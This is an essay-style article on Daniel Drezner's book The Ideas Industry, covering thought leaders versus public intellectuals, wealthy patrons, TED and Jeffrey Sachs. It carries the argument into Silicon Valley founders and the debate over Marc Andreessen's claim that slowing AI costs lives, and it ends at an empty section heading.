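# Daniel Drezner's The Ideas Industry and the debate over tech thought leaders and AI

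## The book's argument in 2017: public intellectuals and thought leaders

*The Ideas Industry* is a 2017 book by the American political scientist Daniel Drezner about how ideas on public policy reach politicians and voters in the United States, and who pays for them. Drezner argues that the market for these ideas has become larger and far more lucrative over the past half century, and that it now rewards people who promote one big idea more than people who criticize many. He blames falling trust in authority, political polarization and rising economic inequality. Most of his material comes from foreign policy and economics. Drezner and others have since applied the argument to Silicon Valley, and it is relevant to current disputes over who promotes artificial intelligence (AI) and who pays for work on its dangers.

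Drezner, who teaches international politics at Tufts University's Fletcher School of Law and Diplomacy, is part of the world he describes. In 2017 he also blogged for *The Washington Post*, held a fellowship at the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and had more than 94,000 Twitter followers, according to Tufts Now's *Pundits for Hire* (2017), an interview with him about the book. A post in CBS News' *Public Intellectual Smackdown* reported his earlier, more cheerful view that today's public intellectuals were as good as the giants of the past and that blogs had widened their audience. The book does not flatly contradict this, since its complaint is about their influence, not their talent.

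### The two types

Drezner uses "the marketplace of ideas" to mean the whole supply of ideas and opinions and how far policymakers and the public take them up. It includes a scholar's book on foreign policy as well as a brand strategist's talk about running climate policy like a hedge fund, given at TED, a conference series that puts short, polished lectures online.

Drezner defines a public intellectual as an expert with enough training to comment on a wide range of policy questions. Public intellectuals mainly criticize, above all bad ideas that pass for accepted wisdom. A thought leader is an "intellectual evangelist", someone who develops a single lens for explaining the world and preaches it to anyone who will listen. *Triumph of the Thought Leader* (2017), an essay Drezner adapted from the book and published in The Chronicle of Higher Education, names the economist Paul Krugman and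 the historian Jill Lepore as public intellectuals, and the foreign-policy writer Robert Kagan and the anti-corporate author Naomi Klein as thought leaders. The label therefore applies to people on both the left and the right. Businesses have done the most to spread the term "thought leadership", which Drezner attributes to their respect for branding.

Drezner calls today's marketplace of ideas the Ideas Industry. It is bigger and louder than before, with conferences, panels and speaking circuits where intellectuals mix with politicians and the rich. Joyner (2017), an academic and blogger, notes in a review for RealClearWorld that its stars can earn up to $75,000 for a speech and give much the same speech to the next audience. Joyner also lists the contrasts Drezner draws between public intellectuals and thought leaders.

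| | Public intellectual | Thought leader |
|---|---|---|
| Range of knowledge | Fox | Hedgehog |
| Main activity | Critic | Creator |
| Attitude to big ideas | Skeptic | True believer |
| Way of reasoning | Deductive | Inductive |
| Claim to attention | Expertise | Experience |
| Outlook | Pessimist | Optimist |

Drezner compares public intellectuals to foxes and thought leaders to hedgehogs. The comparison comes from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who built a 1953 essay on Tolstoy around a line by the Greek poet Archilochus: the fox knows many things, but the hedgehog knows one big thing. Drezner told Tufts Now that thought leaders will fit any problem you give them to the idea they already hold.

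Drezner grants that both types create ideas, so calling one a "critic" and the other a "creator" slightly overstates the difference. The two differ in style and purpose. He compares public intellectuals to peer reviewers, who check a paper before a journal prints it. They are skeptics who explain what is wrong with everyone else's ideas, while thought leaders are true believers who argue for their own.

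The contrast between deductive and inductive reasoning is harder to square with the rest. Deductive reasoning applies general principles to a case, while inductive reasoning builds a general rule from cases. A hedgehog who applies one idea to everything looks deductive. The contrast makes more sense as a description of where the big idea came from. Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School, another of Drezner's thought leaders, drew on case studies of companies for his theory of "disruptive innovation", in which firms with new technologies and business models beat firms that improve their products gradually. People then applied the theory far beyond those companies, including to public education.

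Public intellectuals base their claim to be heard on expertise gained through training, while thought leaders rely on what they have seen or done. Thought leaders are also more optimistic, proposing new policies that public intellectuals usually argue are unlikely to work.

These are ideal types, simplified models that few real people match exactly. Drezner does not treat them as exclusive. As the political scientist Reckhow (2017) points out in *Political Scientists and Philanthropy*, one person may act as a thought leader at some times in a career and as a public intellectual at others. Both types include professors and non-professors. In an earlier article quoted in Good Authority's *Hedgehogs and Foxes*, Drezner complained that universities reward scholars of international relations for being hedgehogs, who repeat one provocative idea as often as they can, whether or not it is right.

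He also thinks a democracy needs both types, and he explains why in market terms. Public intellectuals act as gatekeepers, so when they dominate, barriers to entry are high, new ideas struggle to get in, and debate goes stale. If thought leaders dominate instead, plenty of new ideas arrive, but barriers to exit are high and the bad ones never leave, because nobody has the standing to discredit them. In 2017 Drezner complained that the balance had tipped much too far toward thought leaders.

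### Three trends

Falling trust in authority hurts public intellectuals because they argue from authority. A professor who calls a fashionable proposal nonsense relies on listeners to give a professor's word some weight, and fewer of them do. In the General Social Survey, a long-running poll of Americans, the share with "a great deal" of confidence in education peaked at about 50 percent in 1974 and had dropped to 26 percent by 2012, according to the essay in The Chronicle of Higher Education. By then, the left as well as the right was criticizing universities. Thought leaders lose less because they can rely on conviction and a good story. Drezner also sees a benefit, since outsiders with good ideas get a hearing that the old authorities might have refused them.

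Polarization splits the audience. Each side wants intellectuals who take its side, and public intellectuals, who tend to hold some views from each, satisfy neither. Academics have also moved left, which makes it easy for conservatives to dismiss their criticism. Drezner cites surveys by the University of California, Los Angeles, in which liberals and leftists among academics roughly equaled moderates in 1990; by 2010 liberals outnumbered moderates two to one and conservatives almost six to one. The two trends reinforce each other. In a passage quoted by the policy-research site On Think Tanks, Drezner writes that people no longer accept a common set of facts even where intellectuals agree on them, which gives some thought leaders an incentive to base their arguments on claims that nobody has established as fact.

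His example of a career made this way is the conservative author Dinesh D'Souza. As Joyner retells it, D'Souza started at *The Dartmouth Review*, a student paper, and went on to write *Illiberal Education*, a polemical but conventional book. *The Atlantic Monthly* ran an excerpt, and *The New Republic* and *The New York Review of Books* praised it. D'Souza then found that controversy paid better than pleasing critics. His books became more extreme and brought him television appearances, lecture bookings and documentary films. The work sold even though most serious intellectuals dismissed it. Drezner told Tufts Now that people like D'Souza thrive because they are willing to tell the base "whatever it wants to hear". A bad review in a magazine the base does not read or trust does such a writer little harm.

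In Drezner's account, inequality favors thought leaders because of what rich patrons choose to fund. A century ago, American plutocrats used their fortunes to endow universities and set up think tanks and foundations. Their successors have created their own intellectual salons and publishing platforms, take a close interest in what these produce, and want their giving to have a direct effect on the world. Academics are trained in detachment and tend to raise doubts, while a thought leader offers a patron a positive plan for change and the conviction that it can succeed. Ideas that flatter the rich have a further advantage. A thought leader with a rich backer also has money to answer critics.

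Drezner calls inequality the most important of the three trends, and the word "industry" in his title points to the reason. *The Marketplace of Ideas in the Age of Plutocracy*, in The American Conservative, distinguishes a marketplace, where people with all sorts of needs trade, from an industry, which produces what its customers order. Rich individuals and corporations are now the main customers. The political scientist Musgrave, in *The Ideas Industry, Daniel Drezner [Review]*, describes distrust and polarization as "permissive causes" of the change. They sideline critics but do not by themselves provide the money to promote a big idea. Drezner's ranking is plausible, but it rests more on reasoning and examples than on any attempt to measure the three trends against one another, and Kuo (2017), in *The Ideas Industry*, objects that most of the book's evidence is anecdotal.

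### Jeffrey Sachs and the end of poverty

The most detailed of those examples is the economist Jeffrey Sachs. He began with the makings of a public intellectual. Harvard made him a full professor at 28, and in 1985 he advised Bolivia, where inflation was running at 60,000 percent a year. A profile by the International Monetary Fund (IMF, 2012) quotes Krugman's praise of him as a first-rate theorist who was "also a major political force".

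Sachs's big idea, set out in *The End of Poverty* (2005), was that careful planning and somewhat more help from rich countries could end extreme poverty by 2025. He argued that the solutions were known and needed only money, and that a set of "Millennium Villages" in Africa would prove it. Each village would receive large sums of carefully targeted aid, and success there would persuade donors to extend the program across the continent.

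Sachs quickly found patrons for the project. He started it in 2005 with $5 million from a wealthy donor, and the next year the investor George Soros contributed $50 million toward a goal of $120 million, according to a review on the Whole Planet Foundation's site (2014). The singer Bono used his fame to promote the project.

Many development economists thought the premise was wrong. The best known of them, William Easterly, attributed the failures of aid to a lack of knowledge, not a lack of money. Postrel's *Bono Doesn't Know How to End Poverty* explains that Easterly's *The White Man's Burden* contrasts "Planners", who design grand programs, with "Searchers", who look for what works one problem at a time, and that he thought the piecemeal approach was more likely to succeed. Reason's *William Easterly on Jeffrey Sachs and the Quest To End Poverty* adds that the simplicity of Sachs's formula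 made it ideal for an advocacy campaign.

For years the objections did Sachs little harm. He dismissed his critics and kept his allies. According to Joyner, Sachs had a simple story with a happy ending and told it better than the experts, who had data and a complicated, depressing story.

The villages themselves did more damage. The journalist Nina Munk followed the project for her book *The Idealist* (2013) and found one setback after another; Fry (2013), in *Jeffrey Sachs's failed experiment in Africa*, mentions a livestock market that people abandoned two months after it opened. Munk's book is reporting and does not measure the villages against similar ones outside the project. Carnegie Council's *Jeffrey Sachs Idealist or Extreme Pragmatist* also faults her for dwelling on Sachs's manners. Still, the project had not come close to spreading across Africa as promised. Sachs's reputation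 declined, though in 2017 he was still publishing steadily and television programs still quoted him.

Bill Gates drew a different lesson in *Why Jeffrey Sachs Matters* (2014), an essay for Project Syndicate. He considered the villages a misstep but admired Sachs for taking the risk, noting that venture capitalists consider a 30 percent success rate excellent. This is the taste in ideas that Drezner attributes to rich patrons. But Sachs's position on mosquito nets supports Gates's view. Sachs had wanted to give the nets away when others preferred to sell them, and free distribution went on to reach far more people and cut malaria much further. Silencing Sachs would have meant losing that benefit too, which is why Drezner wants thought leaders to face stronger critics rather than disappear.

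Sachs's case fits Drezner's account of money better than his account of polarization, because Sachs needed donors and an argument they liked rather than a partisan audience.

### More debate, not stronger gatekeepers

Drezner does not want to return to the middle of the twentieth century, when a few editors and institutions decided which ideas deserved a public. He calls that world "a genteel oligopoly". He proposes more argument, in which public intellectuals should examine the claims of popular thought leaders and say in public where those claims fail. His most concrete suggestion, quoted by Reckhow, is "TED talks with discussants". At an academic conference, a discussant responds to a paper as soon as its author has finished presenting it, a role that TED does not have.

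Drezner believes such criticism can work, and he cites the case of Christensen. In a 2014 essay for *The New Yorker*, Lepore re-examined the case studies behind disruptive innovation. Seagate Technology, supposedly defeated by disruption, had doubled its sales the year after Christensen's study ended, and some of his successful disrupters had gone out of business. A second critique followed in a management journal, and opinion in Silicon Valley began to turn. Drezner compares the marketplace of ideas to financial markets, which usually work but sometimes produce bubbles. But Sessions (2017) points out in *The Rise of the Thought Leader* that it took nearly twenty years for anyone to burst this one.

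The Chronicle of Higher Education essay also advises universities to police their own disciplines so that fewer scandals reach the newspapers, show more tolerance for conservative views, and support groups that help scholars bring their work to policymakers. It says administrators should try to persuade foundations to care less about immediate impact and more about long-term investment in scholarship. Drezner did not expect any of the three trends to reverse soon, so critics would have to make their living inside the Ideas Industry as it was. Joyner pointed out that several of the remedies, including larger endowments and a greater role for philanthropists, would send public intellectuals to the same rich donors whose influence had worried Drezner in the book.

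## Wealthy patrons, Silicon Valley and the first critics of the book

Joyner's worry about sending critics to rich donors assumes that donors' money affects what thinkers say. Drezner's book describes how this can happen, and the reviewers argued over how strong the effect is.

### How the money works

An endowment gives the donor little say over any particular book or report. Early think tanks had similar freedom. Joyner recalls the old description of them as "universities without students", where scholars studied what interested them and funders set few conditions.

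Today's rich donors have their own salons and publishing platforms, and they keep closer control over how their money is used. Drezner writes that they "are not hands-off", and On Think Tanks adds that they want to be participants themselves.

Think tanks are in a poor position to refuse wealthy patrons because many of their traditional sources of funding dried up after the 2008 financial crisis, leaving them more dependent on plutocrats, corporations and foreign governments. Sessions retells the book's account of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that turned from research toward activism to satisfy its donors after Jim DeMint, a former senator, became its president in 2012. That year, the billionaire Koch brothers sued for more control of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank whose research sometimes clashed with Republican orthodoxy.

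Thinkers who want this money have a reason to adapt their ideas to suit the patrons. Many of the new rich made their own fortunes and believe they earned them on merit. Public intellectuals are more likely than thought leaders to question that belief and to criticize the arrangements that helped these people get rich. Drezner writes that anyone catering to such patrons "will find it difficult to contradict the narrative of meritocratic achievement". Musgrave argues that thought leaders fit their solutions to the client, and that few clients want to hear that curing a social problem would require them to give up privileges.

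Wealthy patrons take the ideas they like to senior officials, whom they can reach more easily than most professors can. This matters because the patrons' preferences differ from the public's. Drezner cites a finding that only 35 percent of wealthy Americans support spending whatever is necessary for good public schools, compared with 87 percent of the general public.

Consulting firms have also moved into this market. They sell custom analysis to governments and companies, which value it partly because they have paid for it. Joyner points out that the firms can treat their data and methods as proprietary, so outsiders have almost no way to check the results.

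### The TED talk

Drezner's best illustration is TED. In a passage quoted in The Nation's *‘Thought Leaders’ and the Plutocrats Who Love Them*, he argues that its talks are designed to help thought leaders appeal to plutocrats. They last less than twenty minutes, which suits rich people who work long hours and have little time. The format rewards utopian ideas, and no critic responds when the speaker finishes, so a patron can decide to support an idea before anyone has examined it.

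In a case outside Drezner's book, TED declined in 2012 to post a talk on inequality by Nick Hanauer, a rich venture capitalist. TED's head, Chris Anderson, replied that the live audience had rated the talk as mediocre, that he considered its argument flawed, and that only a small share of talks ever reached the homepage. Common Dreams (2012) also quotes his complaint that Hanauer's public relations firm had threatened to accuse TED of censorship. The case shows how much power organizers have over which talks spread, but Anderson's reasons could be sincere. Wealthy audience members might also rate such a talk poorly without any organizer trying to protect them.

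The writer Anand Giridharadas criticized a TED audience in person in 2015, telling people who fitted his description of the comfortable that they might be "part of the problem". This counts against any claim that TED excludes such criticism. But Giridharadas told Fortune (2015) that he had in mind perhaps 20 to 30 percent of Americans, including a secretary at a drug company, rather than the richest 1 percent. Billionaires can more easily accept blame that they share with so many other people.

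### Bought opinions, chosen opinions and silence

A donor might pay someone to defend an opinion they do not hold, or find someone who already agrees with the donor and help make them famous. A thinker might also avoid a subject without being asked, for fear of annoying a donor.

The book contains little evidence that patrons bought opinions. The historian Niall Ferguson told Drezner that he went from Oxford don to thought leader for the money: "I did it all for the money." That explains why he took on so many speeches, columns and television series, but it does not show that he stopped believing what he said. Joyner, who spent about 25 years in and around this world, does not think he ever saw a scholar write something insincere for a client, though he did see thin reports that repeated a funder's views.

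There is much better evidence for selection, in which patrons back thinkers who already hold views they like. Clayton Christensen published his theory of disruptive innovation before Silicon Valley embraced it. Drezner thinks it caught on there because it fitted a worldview in which success goes to the bold entrepreneur. Christensen went on to write eight books and start a consulting company and an investment firm. The columnist Thomas Friedman's work on globalization appeals to businessmen for a similar reason. Jeffrey Sachs had published his plan to end poverty before George Soros backed it. Rules on disclosing conflicts of interest would do little about this, because none of these patrons had to change anyone's mind and everyone involved may be sincere.

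Drezner expects self-censorship too, but the clearest examples come from his reviewers. Joyner writes that funding relationships made it practically impossible for his colleagues to comment on some subjects in their own field, especially when the comment would have embarrassed the funder. The Canadian blog In Due Course describes a well-known intellectual whose speakers' bureau rejected his idea for a book because nobody would want to hear a talk about it. These are anecdotes, and better evidence would be hard to collect because unwritten articles can't be counted.

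### What technology founders believed

If patrons mainly choose ideas they already like, their beliefs matter a great deal. To describe beliefs in Silicon Valley, Drezner used a survey by the journalist Gregory Ferenstein, who presented it in The Guardian's *Silicon Valley's new politics of optimism, radical idealism and bizarre loyalties* (2015). Ferenstein polled 129 technology founders and executives. He also surveyed 595 Americans, according to *Silicon Valley's Influence on the Democratic Party* (2016), a Brookings transcript of an event about his findings.

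The founders saw no inherent conflict between workers and corporations, citizens and government, or America and other nations. They thought change was good in the long run, and nearly all of them believed education could solve most or all problems. In Drezner's reading, they see a political problem as "a piece of faulty code" to be hacked rather than a failure of the system.

The comparison helps to explain their taste in thinkers. Fixing a bug benefits everyone who uses the program, but employers and workers may want opposite things from a labor law, and the losing side will fight. Someone who does not see that conflict will welcome a thinker who offers a fix and have less patience with one who asks who would lose.

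Ferenstein's survey is weak support for a claim about wealthy patrons. Most startup founders are not billionaires who pay for ideas. Ferenstein had been a reporter at TechCrunch, the technology news site that then owned Crunchbase, a database of startups and their founders. In City Journal he writes that he e-mailed thousands of founders chosen at random from Crunchbase and ended up with 147 in his final sample. Even if "thousands" meant only 2,000, about 7 percent of them took part, and they may have been unusually interested in politics. With 129 answers, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points even in a perfectly random sample. He asked only 12 to 14 people his questions about inequality. He was also sympathetic to his subjects, telling the Brookings audience "I am a fan" of the industry's efforts to change the world.

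He later took part in a much stronger study, *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra 2019), published in the *American Journal of Political Science*. It again drew its sample from Crunchbase, but the researchers registered their predictions in advance. In February 2017 they approached 4,245 founders and chief executives, of whom 691 (16 percent) responded. Most of the American respondents were millionaires. The researchers also surveyed 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public.

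One question was whether the government should regulate business tightly and whether it should tax the wealthy to pay for social programs. The table shows the percentage of people who chose each combination.

| | Technology entrepreneurs | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires in the public sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate and redistribute | 18 | 63 | 3 | 32 |
| Redistribute only | 60 | 35 | 21 | 30 |
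| Regulate only | 3 | 1 | 2 | 9 |
| Neither | 19 | 2 | 75 | 29 |

The last column covers only about 70 millionaires, but the founders' answers are distinctive even without that comparison. Eighty-three percent of the founders supported higher taxes on incomes above $1 million, yet 82 percent wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers.

Self-interest does not fully explain this. Broockman and colleagues asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among founders, 93 percent approved of Uber's practice and 96 percent of the florists'. Most of the public thought the florists were unfair. Computer science students at Stanford, who had not yet founded anything, shared much of the founders' outlook.

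Only 24 percent of the founders in the study agreed with a statement of libertarian philosophy, a smaller share than among ordinary Democrats. This differs from Drezner's picture of the patrons, since On Think Tanks, summarizing the book, describes self-made plutocrats as drawn to libertarian policies. The founders accepted higher taxes on the rich but objected to rules and unions that limit what a company can do. That suggests a thinker seeking their support would have risked less by proposing a tax on millionaires than by proposing stronger unions. The startup incubator Y Combinator, then led by Sam Altman, was already putting millions of dollars into an experiment with a basic income, a regular, unconditional cash payment from the state.

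Neither survey covered which thinkers or institutes founders paid for, so the connection to patronage is an inference. Fortune (2025) reports that some technology leaders have since shifted to the right, while many of their employees have stayed liberal. The 2017 figures are therefore evidence about the period when Drezner wrote, but a poor guide to the richest founders today.

### The reviewers' objections

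Several early readers liked the book. Norton (2017) had always disliked the term "thought leader" but finished the book thinking that thought leaders can sometimes make the marketplace of ideas work better. Marginal Revolution (2017), an economics blog, praised Drezner for not idealizing the intellectuals of the past.

Eric Alterman, in The Nation, complained that Drezner understates the power of money. He worried most about the left, where progressives depend on rich donors because labor unions can no longer match the money of corporations and billionaires. Alterman quotes Barack Obama's admission that he avoided certain topics with such donors and became more like them. The founder study supports part of this argument. Three quarters of the mostly Democratic founders wanted unions to have less influence, but only 18 percent of Democratic donors in general agreed. Progressives who relied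 on technology money therefore had more reason to keep quiet about unions than those who relied on other Democratic donors.

Drezner can reply that he ranks inequality above the other two trends and that his cases include well-funded ideas that lost credibility, such as Sachs's villages. He also explains the prominence of economists without appealing to money. In what he calls the "Thanksgiving test", a family at dinner will defer to an economist on economic policy but happily argue with a political scientist. Still, the failure of some well-funded ideas does not answer Alterman's concern about ideas that never found a backer.

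Sessions, in *The New Republic*, borrowed the Italian Marxist Antonio Gramsci's theory that each new ruling class brings its own "organic intellectuals", who turn its beliefs into common sense. Sessions argued that thought leaders do this for the richest 1 percent, and that Drezner's comparison with financial markets hides how the largest players rig the system. The theory explains well why disruptive innovation went unchallenged for so long, but it is a poor account of thought leaders such as Naomi Klein, who attacks corporations, or Dinesh D'Souza, who depends on a partisan audience. The founders' support for higher taxes and universal health care also fits badly with Sessions's claim that the superrich want to weaken social protections further.

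The In Due Course reviewer thought Drezner had paid too little attention to the decline of the mass media. The reviewer argued that journalists are skeptical foxes, much like public intellectuals. Journalists used to ask public intellectuals for comment and enjoyed exposing charlatans, so when newspapers shrink, critics lose both a platform and an ally. Drezner replied that the decline was less pronounced in the United States than in Canada. His reply addresses the size of the decline but not the reviewer's argument about how it weakens critics. The book has a chapter on social media, but On Think Tanks found that it contained only stories of nastiness on Twitter.

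Musgrave compared reading so much about foreign policy to watching an intellectual revolution "through a straw". Drezner's focus is partly deliberate, since On Think Tanks quotes a definition of the marketplace of ideas limited to foreign affairs, but it makes his broader conclusions less secure. Musgrave also argued that influence spreads in more ways than Drezner allows. Thought leaders get their own ideas from somewhere, and Musgrave regularly met people who held outdated academic theories while denying that their schooling had influenced them. If he is right, scholars who have lost the public's attention may still supply many of the ideas that thought leaders promote. Drezner has no good answer to this in the book, because his case studies follow how famous ideas spread from their promoters and rarely examine where those ideas came from.

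Edward Luce of the *Financial Times* found Drezner's remedies weak. A more sympathetic commentary from the Carnegie Endowment (2017), a foreign-policy think tank, read the book as a call for closer criticism of easy answers, using US-China relations as its example. But Luce's objection is hard to dismiss given Drezner's own account of what patrons pay for. Adding a discussant to a TED talk would cost very little, but the organizers would have to want someone to contradict their speakers in front of potential funders.

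## Technology founders and AI promoters as thought leaders, 2018 to 2026

Drezner has himself answered thought leaders in print, where a critic doesn't need a conference organizer's permission. In 2018 he wrote about the "Intellectual Dark Web", a group of academics, journalists and pundits who had very large audiences but saw themselves as outsiders. Eric Weinstein, a mathematician, had coined the group's name and was managing director of Thiel Capital, billionaire Peter Thiel's investment firm, according to Reason's *The 'Intellectual Dark Web' Is Just Rehashing Old P.C. Controversies*. He disliked the piece and asked Drezner to read more of his work before calling him a thought leader. Drezner did, and concluded that "what's true (which is a lot) isn't new and what's new isn't true."

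### A test for thought leaders

Five years later, in *Regarding "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto"*, Drezner turned the remark into a method. He recommends paying close attention to the thought leader's argument, working out which parts are new, and then deciding whether those parts are true. He advises against shouting that all of it is wrong, because much of it is usually accurate and scholars established it long ago. The method suits a professor better than a TED audience, because someone who doesn't know the scholarship can't tell which parts are new. Drezner does not mention this limitation.

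Drezner's post was about Marc Andreessen, who helped develop the early web browser Mosaic and later became a billionaire venture capitalist. In October 2023 Andreessen published "The Techno-Optimist Manifesto", about 5,000 words in praise of technology and markets, on the website of his firm, Andreessen Horowitz. Drezner took this to mean that Andreessen had decided to become a thought leader. Many people mocked the manifesto online, which made Drezner uneasy because he thought so much of it was right. He agreed with the paragraph on foreign policy, in which Andreessen argues that the strength of democracies depends on technology, but thought *Foreign Affairs* essays had been making the same argument for a century. Andreessen's line about technology making "more with less" is simply the idea of productivity growth. Drezner also thought Andreessen had got "a few obvious things wrong".

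### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Drezner returned to Andreessen's manifesto in "The winner's intellectual curse", his essay in *Oligarchic sovereignty*, a forum on technology billionaires (Atal, Taggart and colleagues, 2025). He criticized its claims that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and that letting people die when AI could have saved them is "a form of murder". Drezner called this a severe calculation that ignores many systemic risks. He also thought it consistent with effective accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology, especially AI, as fast as possible. Some of its supporters call anyone who disagrees a "decel".

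Drezner's three steps work well on this claim. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen* quotes him listing car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire among the causes of death that AI could prevent. It is true that new technology saves lives and that some people die waiting for it. The argument is also familiar, since critics of drug regulators have complained for decades about medicines that reach patients late. A government that wants to slow AI should count the deaths that the delay could cause.

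Andreessen adds the word "any" and the charge of murder. If he means only that some people would die who might have lived, he is probably right, but the same is true of speeding AI up. His claim is an argument against every slowdown only if it is about the total number of deaths, which would need much more support.

For a slowdown in AI development to cause deaths, it would have to delay the AI that saves lives. Delaying a new chatbot may not delay the software that brakes a car. The pace of AI development, rather than clinical trials or hospital budgets, would also have to be what keeps patients waiting. If AI would eventually prevent 100,000 deaths a year (an invented figure), a six-month pause that delayed everything by six months would lead to about 50,000 more deaths. If trials and budgets were going to take most of that time anyway, and the pause delayed treatment by only one month,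 it would lead to about 8,000.

Finally, the pause would have to save fewer people than died because of it. If it lowered the chance of an accident that killed a billion people by 1 in 20,000, it would be expected to save 50,000 lives, enough to cancel the larger figure. This example shows that whether a pause would be worth it depends on how dangerous AI is, which Andreessen and his critics disagree about. It doesn't show that a pause would be worth it, because nobody can measure a probability that small.

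Andreessen's charge of murder fails because murder normally requires an intention to kill, and people who want to slow AI don't intend to kill anyone. By his standard, an investor who put money into cryptocurrency instead of medical AI would also be responsible for some deaths.

404 Media objected at the time that Andreessen was attacking a straw man, since most people like technology in general and worry about particular uses of it. That objection fits the manifesto's opening, a long list of evils that "we are told" technology causes, but it fits the passage on AI less well, because some people did want to slow AI down. By 2026 they included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who called on the leading labs that September to pace their development of the most advanced AI, as Froman recounts in *It's Déjà Vu All Over Again*. Sam Altman of OpenAI made a more defensible version of Andreessen's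 argument. *AI, capitalism, and who pays the price* (Bremmer, 2026) discusses his comment that the public must accept some harm from AI because the benefits outweigh it. Altman at least acknowledges the harm, though the people who suffer it may not be the ones who benefit.

The manifesto's author, Marc Andreessen, was influential. Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says* (2023) noted that Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, listened to him, and that he would attend Schumer's forum on AI the following week. Drezner had described this kind of access in 2017, but it doesn't show that the manifesto changed anyone's vote.

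### Billionaires who want to be thinkers

Drezner thinks many Silicon Valley plutocrats are sincerely interested in ideas and want others to take them seriously as thinkers. They go to conferences about big ideas, and some write manifestos. Thiel gives private lectures to people who already share his views. Political economists usually assume that rich people support policies that make them richer, which Drezner thinks overlooks this interest in ideas.

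Sincerity and self-interest are hard to separate here. Andreessen's firm invests in AI, so a manifesto against slowing AI serves his interests whether or not he believes it. Drezner's argument is more useful for explaining which ideas these men adopt. The writer Curtis Yarvin, a former programmer, wants to turn the United States into an autocracy run like a start-up. He has admirers among rich technologists, although it is not obvious how his plan would raise anyone's profits.

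Drezner argues that technology founders form their political views by generalizing from start-ups, the same inductive reasoning he had already attributed to thought leaders. He quotes the political scientist Henry Farrell's view that business plans are "insecure foundations" for theories about the future of civilization. Yarvin's case shows the weakness of this reasoning, because a founder can fire people who disagree and unhappy customers can buy from someone else, but citizens can't easily leave a country. The sample is also biased toward successful founders, since those who ignored all advice and went bankrupt seldom publish their political views.

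Drezner describes effective accelerationism as a variant of the same "rationalist" approach to policy as effective altruism and longtermism, two movements that have shaped work on AI's dangers. He says this approach does not examine its own judgments about risk. His grouping combines people who want opposite things from AI. In support, he cites the economist Robin Hanson's remark that the rationalists decided they were more rational than other people. Hanson made that remark about them in 2021, so it is weak evidence about Andreessen.

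Drezner also argues that these technologists rarely hear criticism. His main evidence is *The group chats that changed America* (Smith, 2025), an article about Andreessen's private group chats. The chats multiplied in the spring of 2020, when Sriram Krishnan, later a White House adviser on AI, started a WhatsApp group for about a dozen leading figures in Silicon Valley. That July, mostly liberal intellectuals published a letter in *Harper's*. Some of the signers then joined a group called "Everything Is Fine" with Andreessen and the conservative activist Christopher Rufo.

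The group lasted about a year. In July 2021 two of its liberal members co-wrote a *New York Times* article against laws that banned the teaching of "critical race theory". The conservatives saw this as a betrayal, and the group broke up. One participant remembered Andreessen going "really ballistic" at one of the two, Thomas Chatterton Williams. The next year Andreessen asked the writer Richard Hanania to make him a chat of "smart right-wing people". Hanania left in 2023, having come to see it as a "vehicle for groupthink", though a friend of Andreessen's told Smith that Hanania was the one whose politics had changed.

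This supports Drezner up to a point. Andreessen spent a year among people who disagreed with him, then asked to be among people who agreed. But Drezner's account is simpler than Smith's. He credits Andreessen with creating the group for the *Harper's* signers, which Smith does not. He also quotes Williams saying that a small group of people was coordinating opinion, but leaves out the start of the sentence, "It's the same thing happening on both sides". Smith once belonged to JournoList, an e-mail group founded by a liberal blogger, and thinks it encouraged conformity too. He also describes a later group with 300 members, Chatham House, where the Democratic billionaire Mark Cuban regularly fought with conservatives.

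The evidence is thin, since Smith interviewed about 20 participants and most of the messages had disappeared. The best support for Drezner, which he doesn't use, comes from a participant who told Smith that the writers in the chats were "bending toward the billionaires", even those who prided themselves on their independence. This can happen without anyone being paid, because a writer who hopes to stay in the group has reason enough to keep an objection to himself.

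Amodei's call to slow down is harder to explain if groupthink is as strong as Drezner suggests. It put the head of a leading AI company at odds with Andreessen on the most important question in the industry.

### From patron to author

The plutocrats in Drezner's 2017 book mainly paid for other people's ideas, but the richest technologists now also write their own. Jeffrey Sachs needed donors for his villages project, and his reputation suffered when the project did, whereas Andreessen has no donors to lose. Andreessen's firm reposted a discussion of his manifesto in January 2026 under the heading "Perennial".

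The critic Evgeny Morozov describes the same change in *The New Legislators of Silicon Valley* (The Ideas Letter, 2025). He calls these men "oligarch-intellectuals" and argues that they "cut out the middleman". Industrial barons paid think tanks to turn their interests into policy papers, whereas the new oligarchs publish their own views, sometimes on platforms they own or have invested in, and start funds that invest according to those views. For example, when Thiel decided that ethical investing was an "ideological cartel", he backed a fund that opposed it.

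Morozov borrows from the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman, who divided intellectuals into "legislators", who lay down rules for society, and "interpreters", who only explain one culture to another. In his account, the oligarchs begin as interpreters, claiming to report where technology is going anyway, and then act as legislators by demanding the laws and subsidies that this future supposedly requires. Morozov's best example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who launched a drone company a few months before writing in January 2024 that Ukraine was losing the drone war.

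Morozov draws on Bauman, Antonio Gramsci, Jürgen Habermas and the sociologist Alvin Gouldner, but never mentions Drezner. Drezner's essay later that year does not cite Morozov either. They seem to have reached similar conclusions separately, including that rich technologists live in an echo chamber.

In explaining the founders' motives, Drezner stresses their wish to be taken seriously, while Morozov stresses profit and control, including control of employees. Morozov cites a 2023 study of political donations by 200,000 employees, which found technology workers among the most liberal in any industry and far to the left of their bosses. He thinks the founders attacked "wokeness" partly to bring these workers back into line. Smith's reporting supports him. Two participants said the early chats rarely mentioned Donald Trump, and executives used them to complain about employees who wanted their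 companies to take political positions.

Morozov goes too far when he compares the oligarchs to Soviet officials who lost touch with reality. He concedes that venture capitalists can still lose money when they are wrong, as those who believed in the office-rental company WeWork did. Owning platforms has not silenced critics either. Drezner published his post about the manifesto on Substack, a newsletter service in which, as Morozov points out, Andreessen has invested.

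### What Drezner thinks of AI, and the charge of hype

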